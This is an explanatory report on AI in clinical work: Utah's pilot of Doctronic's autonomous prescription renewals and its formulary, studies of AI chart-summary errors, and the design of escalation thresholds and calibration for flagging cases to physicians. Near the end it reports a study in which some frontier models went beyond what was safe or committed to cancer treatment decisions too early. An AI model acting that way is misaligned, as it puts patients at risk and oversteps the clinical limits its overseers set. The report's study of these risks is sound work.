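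The list doesn't support this. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* has 190 medicines, including metformin for diabetes, levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, and atorvastatin and other statins for cholesterol. The memorandum's section on the value of an EHR lists kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins. Physicians adjust levothyroxine according to a thyroid blood test. Perhaps the office meant only medicines that need very frequent testing, such as warfarin and lithium, neither of which is on the list. But even if a medicine needs a test only once a year, a service that renews it for 90 days at a time should check whether the patient has had the test.

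### The medicines that are hard to renew

Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about particular medicines on the list, and the memorandum ends with proposals for several of them.

Flecainide treats irregular heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones, especially in people with a damaged heart. A patient whose heart has weakened since the last prescription may need to stop taking it, but may not know that anything has changed. The office proposed removing flecainide and other medicines of its class from the formulary. It gave no detailed reasoning beyond the boards' worry about patients' exposure to such drugs. Asking the patient questions can't fully establish whether a renewal is safe, because that may depend on a heart tracing or scan.

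Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel prevent blood clots, and their main danger is bleeding. Stopping them can lead to a clot that causes a stroke or heart attack, so simply refusing doubtful requests is also unsafe. The office proposed that the AI ask about four things before every renewal: signs of bleeding, symptoms that could indicate bleeding in the brain, new use of aspirin or similar painkillers, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first supply would last only 30 days. Around day 90, a physician would have to see the patient to check kidney function and whether the patient still needed the medicine, then review the case twice a year. The system would release a renewal only if current laboratory results were on file.

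Prednisone and methylprednisolone are corticosteroids, which reduce inflammation. Patients often take them for a few days in falling doses, for instance after an asthma attack. Renewing a short course is usually a mistake, because a patient who needs another one may have a new or worsening illness. The office therefore proposed banning all autonomous renewals of short courses. Other patients take prednisone for years. For them, the office wanted a physician visit at day 60 and every three months afterwards, to check blood sugar, bone density and the adrenal glands. Long-term use can stop these glands from making enough natural steroid, so suddenly running out of tablets can also be dangerous.

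Chlorthalidone lowers blood pressure by making the body excrete more salt and water. It can also lower blood sodium and potassium, sometimes without symptoms. The office asked for a basic blood panel within 30 days of the first renewal and a physician visit at day 90 to recheck blood pressure, sodium and potassium.

For the clot-preventing medicines and chlorthalidone, these proposals come close to the hard requirement that the office rejected for the whole formulary. Doctronic would need actual test results, though not necessarily the full EHR. This seems more sensible than one policy for all 190 medicines, since renewing an antihistamine doesn't require a kidney test.

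The proposals are less consistent about similar medicines. Ticagrelor is on Doctronic's list and prevents clots in much the same way as clopidogrel, but the office did not propose bleeding questions for it. The office proposed requiring a blood test for chlorthalidone but not for hydrochlorothiazide, furosemide or torsemide, which are also diuretics and can also disturb the body's salts. Spironolactone and lisinopril can both raise potassium, and a patient may be taking both. The office seems to have started from the medicines that board members complained about instead of sorting the whole list by the information each medicine requires.

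Doctronic describes all the drugs on its list as "maintenance medications", but some are for short-term problems. They include benzonatate for coughs, several muscle relaxants, and ketorolac, a strong painkiller that patients should not take as tablets for more than five days. Doctronic's shortest renewal is 30 days. The system may well escalate a request for ketorolac, but the list itself would not block it. The physicians in Finland named muscle relaxants among the medicines that drew unnecessary requests, because patients asked to continue treatment that should already have ended.

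Most of a renewal system's risk can depend on which medicines it covers. In a hypothetical example with invented injury rates, a system handles a million renewals. Low-risk medicines account for 990,000 of them and injure one patient in 50,000, or about 20 people. A high-risk medicine accounts for the other 10,000 and injures one in 200, or 50 people. Removing the high-risk medicine would prevent 50 of the 70 injuries and reduce coverage by only one percentage point. This assumes that those patients can get their renewals elsewhere in time, which matters a great deal for a medicine like apixaban.

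The safety record of one formulary is therefore weak evidence about the next. A thousand good renewals of antihistamines and statins would not show that the system can handle a blood thinner. Matt Pavelle of Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the first list was "very conservative" and that the company plans to add medicines once doing so is proven safe. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that the state later showed to the board, reports that the pilot had removed one drug and clarified its process for certain others. The slides don't name the drug, but flecainide is the only one that the memorandum had singled out for removal.

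### Evidence from nurses, pharmacists and software

If nurses and pharmacists can renew prescriptions safely under a written protocol, that suggests much of the work is routine. Delegating renewals can speed up responses, but response times don't show how often a nurse or pharmacist renews a prescription they shouldn't have.

Prudencio and Kim come a little closer to measuring the quality of the checks. Between May 2019 and March 2021, 35 pharmacy students in Hawaii reviewed renewal requests before passing them to the physician. They made 184 recommendations for improving patients' treatment, and physicians accepted 128 (70%). This supports the board, because it shows that a careful reviewer can find things worth changing in supposedly routine requests. However, the 70% can't be read as an error rate, because it doesn't show how many problems the students missed, and a physician may reject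 a reasonable suggestion. The students also left every decision to the physician.

The response to a failed check may matter as much as the check itself. *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care* describes a programme at MedStar Health, a group of clinics on the US east coast, where remote nurse practitioners handle refill requests sent through the patient portal and can offer a same-day or next-day appointment. A nurse practitioner who notices that a patient's last blood pressure was too high can act on it. One physician said that the programme had significantly reduced messages within two weeks, though it left out controlled substances and questionable cases. The study reports physicians' impressions from interviews and does not count errors.

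The Mayo Clinic's display is the best test of rule-based software, although it only advised clinicians, showing them which readings and tests were missing, and did not renew prescriptions itself. Matulis and colleagues compared two groups of practices that received the display with two that did not, from about six months before its introduction to about six months after. They measured the share of patients with high blood pressure whose latest reading was below 140/90. The display made almost no difference to this measure: the share changed by 0.07 percentage points more in the practices that had it (95% confidence interval −4.0 to 4.1). A modest benefit is still possible, and all the practices were already trying to improve blood pressure control in other ways. But the result is a reason not to assume that access to the EHR will make renewals better by itself.

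Language models have much less of a track record. Published tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern prescription review, in which a pharmacist or a program checks an order that has already been written for errors. In *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025), researchers at a hospital in Guangdong and other institutions built a benchmark covering 14 common types of prescription error and tested 18 models on it. The models differed clearly in performance, and a middling one matched the leading general models on short-answer questions after extra training. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026), Liu, Ding and colleagues had pharmacists in Shanghai review past prescriptions with and without a language model that screened each one first. The pharmacists were substantially more accurate and caught more of the problems with the model's help.

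These results suggest that a language model can detect a wrong dose or a harmful combination when it is given the relevant facts. A renewal also requires it to identify which facts are missing. An order for 20 mg of lisinopril can be written correctly and still be a bad choice for a patient whose kidney function has declined since the last visit.

Doctronic's own study has the same limitation. The study, which the company cites in its proposal, compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, co-wrote it. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2%. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these figures convinced the founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely, and also impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. The figures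 are impressive, but urgent care mostly involves new complaints that the patient can describe. The study didn't test whether the AI can detect when a long-standing treatment has stopped being suitable without anyone noticing, which is the board's main worry.

### How carefully physicians renew prescriptions now

The fair comparison for an AI system is what physicians actually do, rather than what the board's letter says they should do. The Mayo figures give some idea of this. Clinicians approved 17,973 of the 19,968 requests for blood-pressure medicines, but only 9,256 requests had all the recommended readings and tests. So at least 8,717 approvals, nearly half, went to patients with a reading or test missing or out of date. The clinicians could see these gaps on the screen as they decided. Physicians without such a display may be less aware of them.

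Approval rates also differed between the two groups of practices that had the display. In both, just under half of requests passed every check, but clinicians in northwest Wisconsin approved 86% of all requests, while those in Rochester, Minnesota approved 95%. By the same reasoning as before, the Wisconsin clinicians approved at least 73% of the requests that failed a check, and the Rochester clinicians at least 91%. Matulis and colleagues did not investigate why the groups differed. If two groups of practices in one health system use the same criteria and still differ this much, there is no single "physician standard" for an AI system to match.

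These figures come from one organisation and one type of medicine, and they don't show whether anyone was harmed. Many of the approvals were probably sensible, for instance if the clinician knew the patient had an appointment the following week.

Still, these findings weaken both the board's case against the pilot and the company's case for it. If physicians regularly renew prescriptions without the recommended tests, it is unfair to reject an AI system just because it sometimes does so too. But common practice is not necessarily safe. Mayo's clinicians at least had the chart, and they or a colleague could order the missing test. Doctronic may never find out that a test is missing, particularly if the patient declines to share the record.

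They also make agreement with physicians a poor measure of safety. The Draft Agreement lists physicians' rate of agreement with the AI as a measure for the pilot's first phase. A program that approved every request at the Mayo Clinic without reading it would have agreed with the clinicians 90% of the time. A more informative test would give reviewers the full charts for a set of renewals, hide whether a physician or the AI made each decision, and count the unsafe approvals from each.

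## Is summarising a chart a low-stakes task?

A chart summary can contribute to a patient's death even though the software decides nothing, as the missing penicillin allergy showed. Summarising looks like a safer place to start than renewing prescriptions because a summary affects the patient only through what a clinician does after reading it. Reviewers can mark a renewal decision right or wrong, but the stakes of summarising depend on how often summaries leave out or distort something important, and on whether readers can tell.

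Some chart summaries only help a clinician prepare for a visit, while others become part of the record. Researchers have mostly studied one example of the second kind, the hospital discharge summary, which the patient's other clinicians read to learn what happened during the stay.

### How software writes a summary

The software first has to select records, because a chart may be longer than the model can take in at once. Developers measure this limit in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. Physicians at UC San Diego tested a tool built into the EHR from Epic, a large US supplier. The tool could handle only 8,192 tokens, including its own answer. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) quotes a physician who complained that this had limited a summary to two notes.

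That tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023. A later Epic tool, tested at a hospital in Groningen in 2025, used GPT-4o and had room for 128,000 tokens. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model received the patient's problem list and certain types of notes in chronological order. It had information on test results, scans and vital signs only if somebody had mentioned them in a note. *ChatEHR*, a page by Stanford's Shah Lab, describes a system that gives the model the whole record, up to 20 million tokens.

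Along with the records, the model receives a prompt, which is a set of written instructions. In Groningen, the prompt specified the format and the intended reader, and included instructions to concentrate on clinically relevant events, leave out routine details and infer nothing that the notes didn't support. Epic keeps the exact wording secret. All departments used the same prompt, which can be a problem because different readers need different facts. Kahl and colleagues suspect that a shared prompt caused some of the omissions in San Diego, where the testers included both emergency and primary care physicians.

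Some systems also link each statement to its source. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues) describes one that Duke University's health system built in-house. Scout searches notes, test results and uploaded documents, then writes an answer with a citation for every claim. If a claim comes from a note, the reader can open a card that shows the relevant passage. The citations make false statements easier to catch, but a fact that the summary leaves out has no citation to check.

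### Kinds of error

The examples in this table are invented.

| Error | What the chart says | What the summary says |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Nothing about smoking | The patient is a former smoker |
| Omission | A scan for pneumonia also showed a lung nodule, which needs another scan in three months | The patient had pneumonia and recovered |
| Wrong date or patient | The patient's sister had breast cancer | The patient had breast cancer |
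| Outdated fact given as current | A cardiologist stopped warfarin in March | The patient takes warfarin |
| Wrong emphasis | The patient was in hospital for heart failure and also had a sprained wrist | Three sentences on the wrist, then a passing mention of heart failure |

Researchers usually call invented details "hallucinations" and group most errors other than omissions under "inaccuracies". The categories overlap. For example, if a summary omits the note that stopped a medicine, an outdated prescription looks current. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes a similar point, that omitting a pending test can make an open question appear settled.

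Some real errors are just as easy to overlook. In San Diego, a cardiology note described a patient's heart valve as severely narrowed, but the summary called the narrowing moderate. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro about earlier pancreatitis in a patient with abdominal pain. The model listed two episodes linked to alcohol but omitted two more recent admissions at which the patient's lipase, an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis, was normal. The episodes it listed were real, but without the later admissions a physician could conclude too quickly that the patient had pancreatitis again.

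### The arguments for and against starting here

Supporters of starting with summaries can point to several safeguards against an error harming the patient. The summary is a draft that a clinician reads and is free to ignore, and nothing is sent to the pharmacy. The clinician often knows something about the patient already and can open the original notes if a statement looks odd.

Without AI, clinicians don't usually read the whole chart carefully either. Kahl and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 million patient encounters in which clinicians spent a little over five minutes reviewing each chart. The hospital patients in Cahoon and colleagues' study had a median of 400 notes each. Those cases were unusually complex, but nobody can read 400 notes in five minutes, so clinicians miss things without AI too.

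A good summary may also improve the decisions that follow. Steinsbekk, Emén and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Information Summarisation and Visualisation Versus Access to More Notes*, ran a randomised trial with three groups of physicians. Physicians with a tool that summarised and visualised the clinical information wrote better care plans without taking longer. Access to more notes without the tool made no difference to the quality of the plans.

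The main argument against calling this task low-stakes is that many decisions can depend on one summary. Suppose a discharge summary doesn't mention that ibuprofen once damaged the patient's kidneys. Over the next few years, clinicians make ten decisions for which this matters, and each time there is a 5% chance that nobody learns of it from another source. If these chances are independent, the probability that the omission affects at least one decision is about 40%. These numbers are invented, but a small risk per decision can add up in this way when a document stays in use.

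Omissions are also slow to find. A reader would have to go through the whole chart to be sure nothing was missing, and then the summary would save no time. For this reason, Cahoon and colleagues think omissions may be more dangerous than hallucinations.

The strength of these objections depends on how many serious omissions there are and whether they can be found without reading the full chart.

### How accurate the summaries are

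The most direct comparison with physicians is *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a University of California, San Francisco study of 100 randomly chosen hospital stays of three to six days. GPT-4 Turbo, by now an old model, wrote the narrative part of each discharge summary from the notes. Twenty-two senior physicians compared these narratives with the ones physicians had written at the time, without knowing which were which. For each stay, two of them also checked both versions against the notes for errors.

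| Errors per summary | Physicians | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 0.86 | 1.75 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Hallucinations | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| All errors | 1.82 | 2.91 |

The difference in hallucinations could be due to chance. Some of the physicians' apparent hallucinations may also have been true, because the physicians could have known things not yet written down.

The reviewers rated the two versions about equally good overall, finding the model's more concise but less comprehensive. On a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7, the model's summaries averaged 0.84 and the physicians' 0.36. Both are below 1, the score for emotional distress or inconvenience. But 11 individual errors could have caused permanent harm or worse. The model made six of them and the physicians five, and ten of the 11 were omissions.

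GPT-4, an earlier model, did worse on a different task at the same university. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) found hallucinations in 42% of the model's summaries of emergency visits and omissions in 47%.

In a New York study, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) gave physicians in training ten minutes with a patient's chart and three minutes to edit each of two summaries, one by a physician and one by AI. The trainees changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the physicians'. Senior physicians then judged the edited AI summaries more complete but found more invented details in them, so some had evidently survived the editing. In San Francisco, the AI summaries were less complete than the physicians'.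 The difference is hard to explain because the tools were different and only the New York ratings came after editing.

The Groningen test was larger, with 292 pairs of summaries from many departments. Eight clinicians rated the AI's summaries slightly less complete than the physicians' and about equally correct. Both reviewers of a pair said they would trust the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%. Both reviewers rejected nine of the AI's summaries and none of the physicians'. Twenty AI summaries scored two or less out of five for completeness. Half left out parts of the clinical course, and nearly half left out the care plan.

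The reviewers in Groningen reported no hallucinations, but they didn't have access to the charts. They could recognise a hallucination only if it was implausible or contradicted the other summary, and could easily miss a fact that both summaries left out. Mehri and colleagues point out that family doctors also read discharge summaries without the hospital's chart. That makes the test realistic, but it is also a reason to worry about errors that only the chart would reveal.

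Live use provides another kind of evidence. From August to October 2025, 11 physicians on a 24-bed Stanford unit received AI drafts by email every morning. The tool, MedAgentBrief, used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Physicians used its text for 57% of discharges. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports their feedback on 100 drafts. They noted omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They saw no potential for harm in 88 of the unedited drafts and a likelihood of moderate harm in one. The other 11 carried some risk of mild harm. (The university's article gives 21, which would bring the total to 110.)

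The draft with the worst rating correctly stated that a patient had changed from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but omitted that the nine-day treatment course was already complete and that the tablets were to prevent infection because of another condition. A physician who read only the draft could have thought the patient was still being treated for the original infection. Independent reviewers later judged this draft to pose no risk, so even experts who know about an omission can disagree on how much it matters.

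The 2% hallucination rate in Stanford's drafts is far below the 42% for GPT-4's emergency summaries, but part of the difference may come from how errors were found. Stanford's physicians reported errors they noticed during their work, and nobody searched every chart for them. The physicians also gave feedback on 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they didn't use, which probably made the results look better.

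Cahoon and colleagues tested newer models more systematically. From Stanford patients' notes, they built 508 questions that a physician might ask when admitting someone to hospital, and physicians checked the reference answers. The best of the 45 combinations of model and method, Claude Opus 4.7 with the most recent notes, included 78% of the facts in the reference answers, and the worst included 28%. In a sample of 50 answers from various models, the patient's record supported 99.2% of the statements. Models at this level rarely invent facts about a patient, but they still leave out many that physicians consider relevant.

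The missing 22% overstates the danger, because the benchmark counts every fact equally, whether it is an allergy or a minor detail. Physicians can also disagree on what a question calls for. When Cahoon and colleagues accepted several valid answers to the same question and counted the most favourable one, the share of facts that models included rose by an average of 12 percentage points. But writing a general summary is probably harder than answering a specific question, because the model must also decide which questions matter. Models released since may do better at both tasks.

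Omissions also depend on how the system selects records. Models that received only the most recent notes did worse on questions whose answers lay far back in the record. For a patient with a cough and breathlessness, Claude Opus 4.7 missed a 2019 lung test showing severely obstructed airflow. It found the test when software first searched the record for passages related to the question. Searching also reduced the text to process by 69% on average. Every method, including search, still did worse on questions that required facts from several hospital stays or visits. A hospital that tests a summary tool only on patients with short, simple records will therefore learn little about how it handles longer or more complex ones.

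### Can anyone check a summary quickly?

The trial at Duke suggests that people can check an AI's answers and still save time. Gao and colleagues had 20 clinicians and other staff each complete ten realistic tasks based on patients' charts, five with only the EHR and five with Scout, whose answers they had to verify. The average time was 9.67 minutes with only the EHR and 6.03 with Scout. Senior physicians scored the results without knowing which tool each person had used. Accuracy and relevance were no worse with Scout, and completeness was 0.84 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10.

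This is good evidence against the claim that checking always cancels the saving. But the tasks were structured, with participants filling in set items for purposes such as a meeting about a cancer patient. Missing information is easier to notice when it leaves an empty box on a form than when it is left out of a free-text summary. The participants also had to check Scout's work rather than read the whole chart.

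Other tools saved less. Physicians at Stanford thought each AI draft saved them more than ten minutes, but the EHR's logs showed at most three. They still reported less burnout, perhaps because correcting a draft feels easier than writing one. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of GPT-4o's summaries, and 45% of the summaries weren't thorough enough. The study found no clear reduction in mental effort.

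A thorough check takes much longer. For *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) asked 25 clinicians to compare summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays with the notes. The team split the summaries into 13,290 statements, and three clinicians judged each one. This took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement. At that rate, a clinician would need more than an hour to check the 30 statements in an AI summary that the paper shows as an example. A physician who knows the patient would be faster, but probably not fast enough to check every summary this way.

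VeriFact software automates the check. It breaks the summary into statements, searches the record for up to 50 facts related to each, and uses a language model to judge whether those facts support the statement. On sentences from AI-written summaries, its verdicts matched the clinicians' consensus up to 92.7% of the time. Individual clinicians agreed with each other 84.7% of the time.

The Duke team used a modified version to monitor Scout and then checked its results by hand for five patients. The tool had passed 170 statements, all correctly, and flagged 17. Eleven of the flags were false alarms, two were for true statements that lacked a proper citation, and four were for real errors, the only ones in the 187 statements. A clinician can review 17 flags much faster than 187 statements, so such a tool is useful even with many false alarms.

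But VeriFact can't detect omissions, because it checks only the statements in the summary. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls this weakness in AI graders "omission blindness". VeriFact also treats the record as true. If a physician signs a discharge summary with an error in it, the error becomes part of the record, and the software may later find support for it there.

To detect an omission, the checker needs to know what the summary should contain. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) has physicians list the key facts for each patient, and several language models then vote on whether the summary includes them. The models' verdicts matched those of a seven-physician panel at least as well as a single physician's did. This method is good for testing a tool on a sample of patients but less practical for everyday use, since someone who knows the chart well has to write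 the list. *OmitEHR* (2026) proposes a way to detect omissions on a larger scale.

None of these measures shows whether patients do better. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review, finds less evidence on outcomes for chart summaries than for AI scribes. *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a randomised trial at UCLA that is much larger than Duke's, with 284 outpatient physicians, but the trial's stated purpose is to reduce physicians' mental workload.

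### Summaries and renewals compared

The two tasks have different strengths on the five properties that determine stakes.

| Property | Autonomous renewal | Chart summary |
|---|---|---|
| How bad an error can be | Depends on the medicine, so a formulary can exclude the most dangerous ones | Depends on the decision that the reader makes |
| How often errors occur | One decision per request, which is right or wrong | Many statements and possible omissions, so minor errors are common |
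| Whether someone notices | No clinician looks first, but a pharmacist or patient may object | A clinician looks first, but can't see omissions |
| Whether there is time to undo the harm | Often weeks for a daily tablet, less for a blood thinner | Until the reader acts, and then it depends on the action |
| How many patients one fault reaches | Everyone whose request meets the faulty rule | Everyone whose record contains the kind of note that the system misreads or skips |

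A patient gets the medicine after a wrong autonomous renewal unless somebody intervenes, whereas an error in a summary can cause harm only if a clinician relies on it. Each summary error is therefore less likely to hurt anyone, but the possible harm depends on the decision the summary informs. An omitted allergy matters far more before an operation than at an eye test. A company can limit the worst case for renewals by shortening the formulary. For summaries, it would have to limit who uses them and for what, which is harder to enforce once the text is in the chart.

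Summaries are harder to evaluate than renewals because a summary has no single correct version, whereas reviewers with the full chart can count unsafe renewals. In Cahoon and colleagues' study, 87 of 100 sampled questions had at least one other valid interpretation, even though they were more specific than a request to summarise a whole chart.

Renewals are also easier to supervise well, provided that the supervisor has the necessary records. A physician reviewing a lisinopril renewal knows to look for a recent blood pressure reading and potassium test, and can see if one is missing, but someone reading a summary has no similar list of what to check for. One advantage of summaries is that a clinician reads every one as part of the job, whereas a company has to pay someone to review renewals and may want to stop.

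A hospital could make summaries easier to supervise by handling part of the task more like a renewal. Ordinary software could copy allergies, current medicines and pending tests straight from their fields in the EHR, and the model would write only the narrative. The model then couldn't leave out what those fields contain, and readers could see when one was empty. This would prevent some of the most dangerous omissions, but not the one in the penicillin example, where the allergy appeared only in an old letter that a model or a person would still have to read.

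## How a system should flag cases for a physician

A renewal system can escalate a doubtful request, which means passing it to a clinician instead of completing it. The plan for staged adoption relies heavily on this safeguard. A system that makes mistakes can still be safe if it escalates the requests it would have got wrong, but escalating every request saves no work.

### Three sources of a flag

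A flag can come from a fixed rule, from the language model's estimate of its own uncertainty, or from a patient or pharmacist who asks for a physician.

| Source | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Dangers that someone foresaw, such as an excluded medicine, a known interaction, an abnormal test result or chest pain | Unusual cases that no rule describes |
| Model's uncertainty | Odd cases, such as an answer that doesn't fit the label on the bottle | Mistakes that the model makes confidently |
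| Patient or pharmacist | Worries that nobody programmed, such as a patient who looks unwell at the counter | Problems that neither of them can see or feel |

Fixed rules are the easiest to test. Legion, a company with its own Utah agreement to renew psychiatric medicines, uses them as hard stops. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI must escalate immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, pregnancy or signs of mania. According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026), the company uses First Data Bank, a drug database, to screen for interactions, allergies and other reasons to avoid a medicine.

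A rule for flagging cases has to be exact. HIT Consultant, a trade publication, advises writing renewal criteria as numbers because staff could misinterpret a phrase such as "well controlled". But an exact rule can still rely on the wrong information. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert about suicidal patients that used diagnoses such as depression from the patient's general problem list instead of the diagnosis at admission.

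Flagging cases when the model is uncertain can catch those that nobody thought to write a rule for. Developers can estimate uncertainty by asking the model how confident it is, looking at the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, or running the same case several times to see whether the answers agree.

Patients and pharmacists can also flag cases. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement*, patients may ask for a physician at any point. Doctronic must also tell pharmacists which renewals come from the AI, and pharmacists can send any of these to a Doctronic physician. But a patient who feels well and wants the tablets has little reason to ask for a review, and the pharmacist sees the renewal only after the AI has approved it, usually without test results.

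### Coverage and residual error

Two numbers describe how well a system escalates. Coverage is the share of cases that it completes without escalating, and residual error is the share of those completed cases that it got wrong. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) defines both for a system that acts only when its confidence reaches a threshold:

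coverage = cases at or above the threshold ÷ all cases

residual error = wrong decisions at or above the threshold ÷ cases at or above the threshold

In Utah, Doctronic's AI completed about a quarter of requests between January and September (fewer than 600 of 2,317), according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers residual error, but not always, as *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) points out. If a model is often wrong when it is most confident, escalating the less confident cases removes many correct decisions and leaves the mistakes.

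In the following invented example, 1,000 patients request a renewal and 40 of the requests are unsuitable. The company can choose between a strict and a loose setting. The example assumes that a review takes five minutes and that the physician recognises every unsuitable request the system flags.

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Requests escalated | 280 | 150 |
| Unsuitable requests caught | 36 | 30 |
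| Share of flags that are justified | 13% | 20% |
| Suitable requests delayed | 244 | 120 |
| Coverage | 720 (72%) | 850 (85%) |
| Unsuitable renewals sent out | 4 | 10 |
| Residual error | 0.56% | 1.2% |
| Physician time | 23 hours | 12.5 hours |

The strict setting prevents six more unsuitable renewals, but it also makes 124 more patients wait for suitable ones. Physicians spend almost 11 more hours on reviews, or nearly two hours for each additional unsuitable request they catch.

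Most flags are unnecessary at both settings, but flagging still finds more unsuitable requests than random review would. Only 4% of all requests are unsuitable, so a physician who reviewed 280 at random would catch about 11 unsuitable ones, compared with 36 among 280 flagged requests.

A company should also treat a residual error rate of 0.56% with caution, because it is based on only four mistakes. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.3%.

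### When escalating is worth it

The basic rule is to escalate when the expected harm of acting exceeds the cost of review plus the harm of delay:

p × H > R + D

Here p is the chance that the renewal is unsuitable, H is the average harm if an unsuitable renewal goes out, R is the burden of a review, and D is the average harm from the delay. H, R and D must be in the same unit. If H is 100 and R and D are 1 each, the system should escalate any request with more than a 2% chance of being unsuitable.

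With the same figures, the strict setting is better than the loose one. Its 130 additional reviews have a total burden of 130 × 2 = 260, while the six unsuitable renewals they prevent would have caused 6 × 100 = 600 in harm. But suppose flagged patients wait a week, many run out of tablets, and D rises to 4. The burden of the additional reviews is then 130 × 5 = 650, which exceeds 600, so the loose setting is better. A company that answers flagged requests within an hour can therefore justify flagging many more of them than one that takes a week.

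This rule is a version of one in C. K. Chow's "On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff" (1970), which research on language models still cites, for instance *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). Chow gave the machine a "reject option", which let it leave a case unclassified. If every mistake counts as a loss of 1 and every rejection as a fixed loss of c, the machine should decide only when its answer has at least a 1 − c probability of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question where c is 0.2. The machine answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" if it is below 20%, and otherwise rejects the case. The exact probability matters only near the thresholds, since 88% and 96% both lead to a "yes". In the renewal example, c is (R + D) ÷ H, or 2%.

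Chow's rule makes two assumptions that rarely hold in a clinic. The first is that the machine's probabilities are exact, and the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against using the rule when they are only estimates. The second, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains, is that whoever gets the rejected case will decide it correctly.

Later work on "learning to defer" drops the second assumption. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) treats the human as a decision-maker who can also be wrong. In the simplest version, the system compares its own chance of being right with the expert's and defers if the expert's is higher. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extends this to a choice among several people, which for a renewal could mean a pharmacist, a family doctor and a cardiologist.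 *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) allows the expert's reliability to change over time, so the system might send a request to a physician in the morning but not at the end of a long shift.

For renewals, this changes the rule to:

(p − q) × H > R + D

The new term, q, is the chance that the request is unsuitable and the physician approves it anyway. If physicians catch only half of the unsuitable requests they review, q is half of p, and the escalation threshold rises from 2% to 4%. How well physicians judge flagged cases is an open question. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians missed more diagnoses and treatments when told that a model had abstained than when they had no model.

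### Do medical models know when they are wrong?

Both versions of the rule need a good estimate of p. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. To measure this, researchers usually sort the answers into bands by confidence and compare each band's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each band.

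Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, asked five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and had them state their confidence with each answer. They then replaced the correct option with one saying there was not enough information to determine the answer, and asked again. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Correct | Average confidence | Chose "insufficient information" after the change | Average confidence after the change |
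|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 19% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 38% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 91% | 16% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 24% | Almost 100% |

GPT-5 was well calibrated on the original questions, while the other models were overconfident. When the correct answer was removed, GPT-5 picked a wrong one in 81% of cases, more often than GPT-4o, but its confidence also fell. Only 19% of its answers were wrong but given with more than 80% confidence, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. A system that escalated every answer below 80% confidence would therefore have caught about three quarters of GPT-5's wrong answers, even though the model seldom abstained. It would probably have escalated many correct answers too, since GPT-5's average confidence on the original questions was only 81%.

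The test is a little unfair because each question still contained all its facts. A model that worked out the right answer but couldn't find it in the list might not classify that as insufficient information. GPT-5 is more than a year old, too. But the results suggest that an external threshold on confidence can work better than letting the model decide when to abstain. Telling the models that clinical details might be missing made little difference to their confidence.

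A newer model can be less cautious than an earlier version. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on cancer treatment decisions and counted how often they went beyond what was safe or committed to a decision too early. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in about 21% of cases, and the other seven in 4% to 8%. Those seven included Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier version of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A company that upgrades its model can't assume that its old threshold for flagging cases still works.

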